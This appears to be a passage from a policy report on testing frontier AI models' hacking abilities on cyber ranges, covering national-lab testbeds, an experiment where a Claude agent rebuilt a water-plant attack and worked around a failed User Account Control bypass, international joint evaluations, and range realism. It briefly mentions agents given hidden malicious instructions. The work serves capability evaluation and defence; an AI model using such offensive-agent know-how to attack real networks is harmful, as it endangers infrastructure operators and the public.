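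Sandia also has a platform that could serve as a target for a frontier model. *SCEPTRE* (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform, which emulates operational technology. Sandia has not announced a test in which a frontier model attacks it.

Idaho National Laboratory is concerned with AI mistakes as well as attacks. Huffman (2025) explains in *TAIGR* that AI can predict outages and suggest actions to grid operators, but those suggestions may be plausible but wrong. The laboratory's voluntary programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), aims to find such errors before they destabilise a real grid. The laboratory can test AI-assisted controls on its own full-size power grid, which handles up to 138 kilovolts. As of August 2025, the programme's working groups had not yet developed their testing procedures.

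Idaho National Laboratory describes its 890-square-mile site as isolated and configurable. The laboratory is outside the NNSA, so it could offer real equipment for hacking tests without holding the tests beside nuclear weapons research. TAIGR tests AI that helps run the grid, so it does not provide hacking tests of this kind.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, already tests AI models on a cyber range. According to NLR, its ARIES Cyber Range emulates local and long-distance power networks and connects to real cloud services. In one project, NLR staff attack AI models that detect intrusions into groups of small energy sources, to test the models' robustness. On UK AISI's ranges, the AI attacks the network instead, but an official could truthfully describe either kind of work as AI testing on a cyber range.

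### Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker, which CESER and Lawrence Livermore introduced in July 2026, comes closest to a permanent facility for measuring what a model could do to an industrial system. It extends Mjölnir to language models and agents that work in power systems and other operational technology. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, prompts, tools and surroundings.

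In "configuration transfer", one of Stormbreaker's two main methods, testers change one or more parts of the setup and measure the effect. For example, they could give an agent a network scanner for one set of attempts and remove it for the next, leaving everything else the same. If the agent then failed much more often, they would know that its success depended heavily on the scanner. This could help testers tell a weak model from a badly configured agent.

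In "limit discovery", testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. When the Astra models solved Zero Energy, UK AISI had no harder version to give them. A range with adjustable difficulty would stay useful for longer, although someone would still have to build the harder versions.

The announcement does not specify which equipment Stormbreaker emulates, whether any of it is physical, or what a typical task requires an agent to do, and it gives no results. The department says that operators can use Stormbreaker to find out how well AI could "be used in offensive or adversarial contexts", so the testbed is at least designed to measure offensive ability.

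The intended users are mostly defenders, such as utilities, grid operators and energy technology companies, who can ask the department for a demonstration or propose a joint project. They would normally have the public version of a model, whose refusals could hide its hacking ability. The department also invites national laboratories and "other organizations" to take part. CAISI or a developer could therefore in principle bring a version with reduced safeguards, but neither has announced doing so.

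Offensive tests would fit the aims of AI-FORTS, the CESER programme that handles requests to use Stormbreaker. One of its three goals is to defend energy systems against attackers who use AI, and the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists developing evaluation methods to anticipate those attacks as part of this work. Such tests may also receive funding, since ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the department's 2027 budget request shifts cybersecurity research towards AI.

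### Claude and the simulated water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a simulated water treatment plant, in the best-documented hacking experiment between a developer and a laboratory. The experiment was meant to help defenders, who usually receive only a written description when someone else discovers a new attack and have to rebuild it before they can check whether their own systems would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) estimates that rebuilding a sophisticated attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

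The researchers built an agent called ALOHA to do most of this work:

1. A person gives the agent a description of the attack in ordinary language.
2. Claude turns the description into a sequence of actions, using tools that the researchers wrote in advance. ALOHA works together with Caldera, free software from the non-profit MITRE that automates parts of a simulated attack.
3. The agent launches the rebuilt attack on the original target system, in an isolated, offline environment. If a command fails, it looks for a fix.
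4. Defenders improve their protections, and the agent attacks again.

The plant is part of the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a set of platforms that PNNL and another national laboratory manage for CISA. A commercial model has therefore already attacked one of CISA's platforms, although CISA does not list model testing among its AI work.

The attack had more than 100 steps, and rebuilding it took three hours instead of several weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that when one of the prepared tools failed to get around User Account Control, a Windows feature that limits what programs can do without approval, Claude chose another known technique that worked. Loc Truong, who led the project, described what may be the same incident in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*.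 A broken network connection had stopped the agent from downloading a file it needed, but it reached its objective without the file.

The figure of several weeks is PNNL's estimate, and neither organisation reports having a human team rebuild the same attack for comparison. Truong's colleague Kristopher Willis gave SIGNAL Media a similar example, though from recollection rather than a controlled experiment. He said a person needed 20 to 30 days to work through a leaked manual from the Conti ransomware gang and rebuild its methods, while ALOHA took about an hour.

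The accounts also differ on what took three hours. Anthropic says it was reconstructing the attack, whereas Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says it was defending against it. Anthropic's version is more likely to be right, because the laboratory itself compares the three hours with the weeks that reconstruction normally takes.

ALOHA probably saved most of the time by preparing the attack faster. Truong said an action that takes a person several minutes might take ALOHA a millisecond. But at five minutes per step, a person could carry out 100 steps in a little over eight hours, so the rest of the weeks an attack usually takes must go into writing it, adapting it to the target and fixing errors.

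The experiment has serious limits as a measure of hacking ability. The agent had a description of the attack, while an agent on The Last Ones must find its own route through the network. Following a description through a hundred steps may be easier than discovering 32 steps without one. The researchers had also written some of the tools, and they did not publish the number of attempts or a success rate. Sonnet 4 is far behind the strongest models of 2026, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of what current models can do.

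The experiment is better evidence of how much an agent could speed up the work of someone who already knows how an attack works, such as a criminal with a leaked manual. It also shows that a developer and a laboratory can arrange such experiments under existing law, with money from the laboratory's own research budget. Testers could use the same plant for a capability test by withholding the description, using a current model and recording every attempt.

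PNNL wants to try ALOHA on other kinds of systems and use it to check whether software patches work. Truong would like to release it as open-source software, but Willis was reluctant to promise this because the laboratory's approval process is long and may end in refusal.

### The classified nuclear test

The main precedent for testing a frontier model in secret is the NNSA's pilot with Anthropic, which began in April 2024 and tested whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA ran the tests in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed to be a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

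Anthropic kept the findings secret but later described the classifier that it and the NNSA developed as a result, after a year of testing. The classifier picks out conversations about making nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't give Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic says the agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier, tested it on hundreds of invented prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels.

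The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8% ÷ 5.2%). Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, so the classifier has to handle far more harmless prompts in use than it did in the test, and the lack of false alarms in the test is weak evidence of how often they will occur. In use, the classifier did raise false alarms about some discussions of events in the Middle East, which a second system that reviews flagged conversations together identified as harmless.

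The nuclear test is a useful but incomplete guide for hacking tests. It showed that a developer and a security agency can bring a closed commercial model into a secret environment, and that the agency can then pass on practical lessons without revealing what it knows. The NSA could similarly give developers warning signs based on its classified benchmark.

A range trial is harder to arrange than a test of nuclear knowledge, which experts can conduct largely by asking questions and judging the answers. An agent on a range also needs tools, a target network and containment that holds if it misbehaves. The NNSA may also have had less time pressure, since no public account indicates that it received either model before release, and so its test probably did not have to fit within a limited period of access.

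### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos has run a frontier developer's models on a classified network since 2025, but for research rather than to test them. NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models were running on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and their research includes how plutonium ages.

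The same distinction applies to other partnerships, even when participants talk about testing. In February 2025, nearly 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories "tested" models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic*. They tried the models on scientific tasks such as planning experiments and searching the literature. OpenAI also has a memorandum with the Energy Department on using AI and advanced computing for the department's research.

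Some of OpenAI's work with Los Alamos was closer to safety testing. The NNSA mentions joint projects that improved AI safety and assessed the models' reasoning. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* adds that OpenAI and the lab evaluated the safety of multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Neither source describes a test in which a model attacked a network.

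Venado is still relevant to a classified range because running the model on government computers keeps details of the target network from the developer. OpenAI accepted that arrangement for scientific work, but it might hesitate to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

### Agreements between the Energy and Commerce Departments

CAISI might already have an agreement to build on if it wanted to use a laboratory for hacking tests. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST divides the testing of AI models between Energy and Commerce, NIST's parent department. Energy leads both classified and unclassified tests of nuclear risks, and also tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce leads unclassified tests in several fields, including hacking, and negotiates with developers for access on behalf of both departments. Energy promises its "best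 effort" to meet Commerce's requests for supercomputers and cloud-based testbeds, some of which are classified.

The memorandum does not assign classified hacking tests to either department. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role in those tests. CAISI's newer agreements with developers also permit classified testing, so the 2024 division of work may no longer match what the departments do.

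The memorandum took effect in August 2024 for five years, though either department can leave with 30 days' notice. It is not legally binding and provides no money. If it is still in force, CAISI could ask for a classified testbed now, but it might have to pay for work at an NNSA laboratory because of the legal limit on the NNSA's AI spending.

On 4 August 2026, NIST announced another memorandum, with the Energy Department's Office of Science, covering research under the Genesis Mission in fields such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST's contribution includes a two-year project with MITRE to develop agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids, water plants, hospitals and other infrastructure and repair the damage. Another project applies AI to manufacturing, starting with drones.

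The announcement mentions neither CAISI nor tests of frontier models, so it is not evidence of a plan for a shared range. The agents would defend networks, although their developers may need to test them against realistic attacks.

### Access and published results

| Facility or project | Subject of the test | Who has access | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware testbeds at seven laboratories | Chips and computer designs, and some AI models | Outside researchers at some, project partners at others | Many research papers, but no named results for AI models |
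| Mjölnir, Lawrence Livermore | How well an uploaded model withstands attacks | Energy companies, vendors, laboratories and other qualified organisations | None announced |
| Stormbreaker, Lawrence Livermore | How models and agents perform in power systems, including as attackers | Energy companies, laboratories and others, on request | None announced |
| STAISYS, Sandia | How AI built into energy systems withstands attacks | Not stated | None announced |
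| TAIGR, Idaho | Reliability and security of AI that helps run the grid | Utilities and vendors that volunteer | None announced |
| ARIES Cyber Range, NLR | Weaknesses in AI that protects energy equipment | NLR and its partners | None announced |
| Simulated water plant, PNNL | How quickly a Claude agent rebuilds a known attack | PNNL, which manages the platform for CISA | Time taken, but no success rate |
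| Classified nuclear test, NNSA | Whether Claude gives out dangerous nuclear information | NNSA staff | Findings secret, though Anthropic published the classifier's scores |
| Venado, Los Alamos | None, as scientists use OpenAI's models for research | Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories | Not applicable |

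## Testing capacity in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France all have AI institutes that have worked with UK AISI on joint tests. Joining such a test takes much less than running one, since a country can contribute translations or analysis without ever operating a model. To judge whether a country could run a range test itself, outsiders can check five things:

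1. Staff and a budget, because people have to tune the agent, repair the range and read the transcripts.
2. Access to unreleased models, or at least to models that the public can't use.
3. A range that the institute owns or has the right to use.
4. Published cyber evaluations of its own, which let others examine its methods.
5. A working link to the national cyber agency, which knows how attackers break into the country's networks.

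UK AISI does well on everything except access, which depends on the developers, as Anthropic showed when it withheld Mythos 5.1. A country can also make up for a weakness with another country's help. CAISI, which has a small budget, did this in a joint test on a British range.

### The institutes and the cyber agencies

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. South Korea's belongs to ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute shares the initials CAISI with the American centre. France's INESIA is a network of existing public bodies rather than a single laboratory.

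ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is a member of INESIA, so France has a formal link between AI testing and cyber defence. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, said in Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* that the agency handled an average of ten reports and four incidents a day in 2024 and 2025. Range builders could use that experience to decide which weaknesses a realistic French network should have.

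ANSSI is still developing its own AI evaluations. In August 2026 the agency invited bids for an outside check of its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). It had received many requests to assess products and systems that contain AI. Checking the security of such products is closer to testing robustness than capability, so this work would not necessarily lead to a cyber range.

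The other four countries have separate cyber bodies. South Korea has the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), Singapore has its Cyber Security Agency, and Canada has the Communications Security Establishment, a signals intelligence agency like the NSA and GCHQ. Japan's NICT, a public research institute for communications technology, trains the people who carry out national cyber defence but does not direct it.

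The contributor list in the report on the institutes' largest joint exercise, described below, gives a rough indication of staff numbers. The list omits affiliations, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that names from the lead institutes come first, followed by those from the other members in alphabetical order by country. Read this way, the list contains about twelve people from Singapore, nine from Canada, seven from South Korea, six from France and three from Japan.

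These figures are a poor measure of total staff, because some contributors may work for partner organisations and an institute may employ many people who had no part in the exercise. Singapore also led half of the exercise, which takes more people than joining it. Still, a team of three to nine could more easily read the transcripts of ten range attempts than build and run a range.

### Restricted models in 2026

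Foreign governments wanted Claude Mythos for defence. By May 2026, Japan was negotiating with Anthropic and preparing an environment for using the model, according to Japan Today's *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns*. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister on 12 May that access would come within two weeks.

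In June the Japanese government and some banks got access to Anthropic's latest AI model. Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* adds that major banks had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The ministers who spoke about the arrangement were responsible for finance and cybersecurity, and the press accounts do not mention Japan's AI institute.

South Korea also got access to Mythos through its cyber officials. On 3 June the Science Ministry announced that KISA had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model to find and fix software weaknesses. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was expanding access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

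Nine days later, American export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took effect. *美 정부, '미토스5' 외국인 사용 금지령에 …韓 AI 보안 정책에 불똥 튈까* (심, 2026) describes alarm in the Korean government and at large companies that had planned to rely on the project. The order named only these newer models, so KISA may have kept the version it had just received.

*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reports calls for South Korea to develop its own model and to use its importance in chip manufacturing as leverage. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about foreign models also sped up the government's plans. The science minister hoped to have a security model by the end of 2026, trained by adding security material to the data for an existing Korean project, according to a *Register* report relayed by SoylentNews.

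A Korean model would give KISA a tool that the US government can't switch off, but testers would still need to find out what an attacker could do with the world's strongest model, which will probably be American or Chinese.

Access narrowed again in September, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States and offered South Korea only Fable 5.1, according to *앤트로픽, 최상위 AI '페이블·미토스 5.1' 공개…한국은 페이블만 이용 가능* (김, 2026). So at launch, none of the five countries had the version most useful for a capability test.

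In May, Joffrey Célestin-Urbain, president of the French cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber, complained in Alliancy's *“La dernière fenêtre cyber” pour éviter le cataclysme Mythos* that Europe was extremely marginalised. His organisation expected an open version of a model like Mythos, probably Chinese, within six to ten months. Anthropic's expansion in June may have reached French organisations, but public reports name only Japanese and Korean ones.

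Unlike the access UK AISI usually gets, Japan's and South Korea's came weeks after Anthropic had announced the model and went to organisations that wanted to protect their own systems. KISA could in principle have run Mythos against a range, but it is not public whether Project Glasswing's terms allow this. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports that by November, Japan was planning to ask American AI companies for early data on software vulnerabilities. Such data would help Japan patch its systems sooner, but it would not show whether a model could get through a network on its own.

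### Ranges that train people

NICT runs exercises called CYDER, in which staff of public bodies practise responding to a pre-planned attack on a simulated office network. KISA also holds exercises for security staff. Both kinds of exercise use simulated attacks, but neither tests an AI agent.

To test a model on a training range, staff would have to remove the prepared attack and let the agent look for its own route of attack. They would first have to check that a route exists or decide that the agent must find one. Software would have to restore every machine after each attempt and record each command. Staff would also need to seal off the network more tightly, since a trainee is unlikely to attack an outside company but an agent might.

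A country that trains people on a cyber range already has servers, software and staff who can design scenarios, which makes it easier to convert the range into a test site for AI models. But UK AISI found existing training ranges unsuitable for its tests, so a training programme is weak evidence that a country can test frontier models.

### The joint testing exercises

The five institutes' published work on hacking comes partly from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network now concentrates on the science of testing.

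By October 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had published three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise and presented it in Paris in February 2025. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the aim as making tests work better in different languages.

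In the language tests, Singapore ran two open-weight models on more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. Adan and colleagues report that the AI model and the human checkers disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese, at 18.9%. Relying on the automatic scores alone would have led to wrong conclusions about how the tested models behaved in Japanese.

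The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, while Canada, South Korea and Kenya helped analyse them. None of the five countries covered here ran a model in that strand.

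Some of them did more in the other strand, where Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, and France and South Korea ran variations. The Australian government's page on the exercise, International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), counts Japan among the leaders, but Seah and colleagues do not record Japan as having run or analysed the hacking tests. France is indirectly connected to those tests because the EU's AI Office is one of the three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

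### What the hacking tests measured

The institutes tested the models on capture-the-flag puzzles rather than a cyber range. They used Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, which has 79 easier ones. They ran two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F in the report, and normally gave each model ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. They then changed one setting at a time to see how much the scores changed.

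| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Average success on InterCode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that reached the token limit | 81% | 19% |
| Failed InterCode attempts with signs of a fault in the test environment | 13% | 40% |

The choice of puzzles affected the results more than anything else. Both models succeeded more than six times as often on InterCode as on Cybench. Model E was 11 percentage points ahead of Model F on one collection but only about two points ahead on the other, so two countries using different collections would have measured different gaps between the models.

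Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, also affected the results. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E tried about 142% more distinct commands, but the extra commands were mostly unproductive and its average score fell by about 39%.

Model F's scores hardly changed with temperature. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F's other settings ruled out unlikely words and so limited the effect of the extra randomness. Their summary of findings reverses the two models and describes Model F as the sensitive one. This is probably a mistake, because the detailed results and statistical analysis both point to Model E.

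Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Model E used up its tokens by repeating itself, while Model F tended to give up early. This finding has not held for stronger models, which have benefited from much longer attempts on The Last Ones. Seah and colleagues had warned that a limit of 2.5 million might be too low for more capable models.

The testers also examined failed attempts. In one InterCode task, both agents failed all ten times. In the example the testers examined, the agent could not download a file that they could open in an ordinary web browser, so the fault probably lay in the test environment. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

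A keyword search for such problems flagged many more of Model F's failures than Model E's, so Model F's true ability was probably higher than its score. The figures in the table do not show that these problems caused 40% of Model F's failures, because the search was crude and an agent could often work around the fault.

### Comparing results between countries

If Canada reported that a model had succeeded on 60% of tasks and Japan reported 40%, the difference could come from the puzzles, the temperature setting or a blocked download. The institutes addressed some of these sources of variation by sharing software. They ran Cybench with code published by CAISI, a US body, although the United States is not a listed participant in the exercise. They also used UK AISI's suggested format for messages and tool calls.

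The institutes would also have to agree on what counts as success. On 57% of the InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. One institute could correctly report 30% and another 97% for the same agent on the same task.

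Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. This doesn't show that five attempts are enough on a range. InterCode's average covers 79 different tasks, so five attempts at each give 395 results, while five attempts at taking over a range give an institute only five results to average.

The exercise did not directly measure how well countries agree, and its report breaks down results by model, puzzle collection and setting rather than by institute. A better check would have each institute run the same model with the same settings on its own computers and publish the scores side by side. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the institutes could look for the cause before testing a model whose release depended on the result.

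The same check would be harder on a range, because two institutes would need the same starting machine, passwords, firewall rules and defensive software as well as the same prompt and tools. The simplest way to do this is to use the same range.

### Whether smaller institutes need their own ranges

If each of the five institutes built its own range and took as long as UK AISI took on Zero Energy, they would need about 25 months of team time in total, and their results would still be hard to compare. Using an existing range would take much less time. If each institute made ten attempts of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, they would need 770 hours of range time between them. This would take about 32 days on one copy of the range, or about eight days on four. The tokens would cost each institute about $1,700.

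The institutes could share a range in three ways:

- The host runs the test and sends its partners the results. This is the cheapest arrangement, but the partners have to trust the host's choice of settings and its reading of the transcripts.
- A partner runs its own agent on the host's range over a secure connection. It controls the test and keeps its own records, while the host can still see what happens and can end the access.
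- The host gives the partner a copy of the range. The partner can then repeat the test whenever it likes, but each copy makes it more likely that the range leaks and ends up in a model's training data.

Adan and colleagues distinguish between authority over a test's design and authority over the computers, data, money and model access it needs. In the three joint exercises, the lead institutes had both. Canada and Kenya had no documented part in running models in any of them. Because Canada is a rich country, poverty alone doesn't explain who ran the tests.

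Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis. The reports may also leave out some of what participants did. More broadly, they found that control over a test's design never gave more than partial independence without control over its infrastructure. This finding calls for caution because they define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat a test, and because the evidence comes from twelve African projects.

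Their method nevertheless suggests a cheaper option than building a range. They treat an evaluator as controlling its infrastructure if a provider can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. One of their two most independent projects, at South African universities, used the universities' computers and paid cloud services. By the same standard, an institute with a firm contract to use a foreign range for several years would not need to own one. The contract would also have to let the institute choose its own settings, repeat tests and publish without the host's approval.

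Access to a shared range does not include access to a model to test on it. A Korean team with full use of a British range would still have needed American permission to run Mythos 5.1 there. Open-weight models can be run without such permission, and some, such as Kimi K3, are now capable enough to be worth testing. The smaller institutes could start with these models and gain experience before a developer trusts them with an unreleased one.

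If every country relied on a single range, they would also share its mistakes. The router fault in Zero Energy would have misled five institutes in the same way, and their agreement would have made the result look more certain. A second range built by a different team would offer some protection, and the institutes would not need five ranges to get it.

Local conditions are another reason for a country to build its own test site. A Korean or French company's network has files in its own language and may use software that is rare in Britain. In the fraud and data-leak tests, Canadian researchers found that language may affect how agents behave. Agents given a harmless task with malicious instructions hidden in it behaved more safely in Farsi than in English. The researchers thought the agents were worse at carrying out the Farsi instructions, and expected the danger to grow as the models improved.

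That test used invented tools and 2025 models, so it is only weak evidence of how today's agents would perform on a Korean network. An institute could check this cheaply by translating the documents on a shared range and comparing agents' scores in the two languages. If the scores stayed the same, the institute would have little reason to build a separate range just because of the language.

A national range is easier to justify when it contains secrets. The Communications Security Establishment or ANSSI might want to reproduce a real government network, or a method it has seen a foreign intelligence service use. Neither agency could easily do this on another country's range. Guaranteed use of a shared range would serve the smaller institutes better for most tests, with national ranges for secret or unusual systems.

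Shared ranges would still require people in each country who can run an agent and recognise a faulty result. Among the five, Singapore has the clearest public record of this work, because it ran the main tests in the fraud and data-leak strand. Singapore AISI has also published a test of data leaks by agents that use tools. Neither is a hacking test, but staff running a range test would also have to set up agents and check their transcripts.

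### The five criteria by country

"Nothing public found" means that a search found no public information. "Not assessed" means that the country may or may not have the capacity. The staff figures are the estimates from the list of contributors to the July 2025 exercise.

| Country | Staff and budget | Access to unreleased or restricted models | Range | Published cyber evaluations | Link to the cyber agency |
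|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 3 contributors; budget not assessed | Mythos for the government and some banks; for the AI institute, nothing public found | NICT trains people; tests of AI agents not assessed | No documented role in the July 2025 hacking tests; own evaluations not assessed | Not assessed |
| South Korea | About 7 contributors; budget not assessed | Mythos for KISA; for the AI institute, nothing public found | KISA trains people; tests of AI agents not assessed | Helped analyse the July 2025 hacking tests; own evaluations not assessed | Not assessed |
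| Singapore | About 12 contributors; budget not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Agent tests on fraud and data leaks; own hacking evaluations not assessed | Not assessed |
| Canada | About 9 contributors; budget not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Helped analyse the July 2025 hacking tests; own evaluations not assessed | Not assessed |
| France | About 6 contributors; budget not assessed | Nothing public found | Not assessed | No documented role in the July 2025 hacking tests; own evaluations not assessed | ANSSI belongs to INESIA; joint work on hacking tests not assessed |

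## What makes a target network realistic

A range is realistic for a particular question if a model's success on it predicts success against the real networks the question is about. The Last Ones, for example, is a reasonable test of whether a model could take over a small, neglected company network, but a poor test of whether it could take over a bank.

### Prediction, appearance and difficulty

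Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model could take over a typical hospital network. They test it on a range that 90% of the models able to do this would complete. If 60% of the models unable to do it would complete the range too, perhaps because nobody defends it, a success raises the officials' estimate only to 27%. If just 10% of the unable models would complete it, a success raises the estimate to 69%. This follows from Bayes' rule:

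odds after a success = odds before × (completion rate of able models ÷ completion rate of unable models)

The ratio of the two rates is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. Making a range harder does not necessarily raise the ratio. If the builders added an obscure cipher that stopped most models, 30% of the able ones and 20% of the unable ones might get through. The ratio would still be 1.5, so the officials would learn no more from a success than before.

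How a range looks doesn't matter in itself either. Staff photographs and a company logo make it look real but don't change either completion rate. A password in an old email does change them, and it makes the range more realistic if attackers often find passwords that way.

The rates in this example are invented, and measuring real ones would mean attacking many real networks. Testers instead have to judge what a range lacks and how much each gap raises or lowers the score. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, since Help Net Security reports that better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results. But the models could do worse against a real company if it had a security team.

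### Size and clutter

A small range makes the task too easy, because an agent has less to search and fewer false leads. A tidy range can make it too hard, because it lacks extra ways in, such as a forgotten server with an old password. Zero Energy is both small and tidy. It also runs entirely on the fictional company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual, since most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts. This could make the range easier or harder to attack than a typical network, because cloud services may block some of the attacks that worked on Zero Energy but have weaknesses of their own.

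*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides some evidence that larger networks are harder to search. Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour on each of eight simulated networks and captured every flag on four small and medium ones. On a network of 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30 flags, because it never found the connection to the section with the databases. However, the networks also differed in layout, and an hour is a tighter limit on a large network than on a small one.

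The number of machines is a poor measure of size. On two commercial ranges, the same model needed about four hours to take over a simulated company with roughly 20 machines, but about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, for a scenario with roughly 15. The smaller scenario had two separate organisations, so the agent had to find a way into each. Identical machines add little, because an agent that can break into one can break into all of them, as with the ten web servers that shared a flaw in the 30-machine network.

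### Ordinary users and traffic

Zero Energy has no real users, and Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI did not test whether an agent could exploit users once it was inside a network. Without users, an agent cannot use some routes of attack, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, so its score may be too low. Users also produce traffic in which an attacker can hide, so an attacker may be unrealistically easy to spot on a range with monitoring but no users. But users can notice that something is wrong and report it, so leaving them out may also make a score too high.

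*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that compared automatic network defenders. The researchers included simulated users in some runs, chosen at random. They also varied the attacker's strategy and removed some machines. Each defender's score included a penalty for its defensive actions. The defender with the best average score waited 94% of the time, and in some runs it let the attacker into the part of the network containing the users' machines. It scored best largely because it incurred lower penalties for defensive actions.

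This suggests that a sensible defender may tolerate some intrusion to avoid disrupting the network. The experiment did not test frontier models as attackers, so it can't show whether simulated users would raise or lower AISI's scores.

### Defenders who detect and respond

Results from a range without defenders overstate how well a model would do against an organisation that has them. In April 2026, AISI said it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response. But Zero Energy has no security team, so AISI has yet to publish a result from a range where defenders respond.

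*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested the effect of defenders by running the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defenders were either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. On the two simulated networks in the next table, each session lasted an hour, and the two defending models got almost identical results.

| Network | No defender | One defender on one machine | A defender on every machine | One defender controlling all machines |
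|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine made little difference to the larger network because the attacker could go around it. On the 30-machine network, the defenders held the attacker to zero by blocking nearly all incoming connections, which made every server unreachable. Doing this at a real company would stop the attacker but also halt the company's business. The defenders also had administrative access to the machines they protected. These results therefore exaggerate what a defender could achieve while keeping a company running.

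The two commercial ranges were a more demanding test. The defenders received a map of the network, all the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

| Range | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| One company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| One company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| One company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
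| Two organisations | None | Four sessions, 4 to 22 hours | 3, 8, 3 and 16 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

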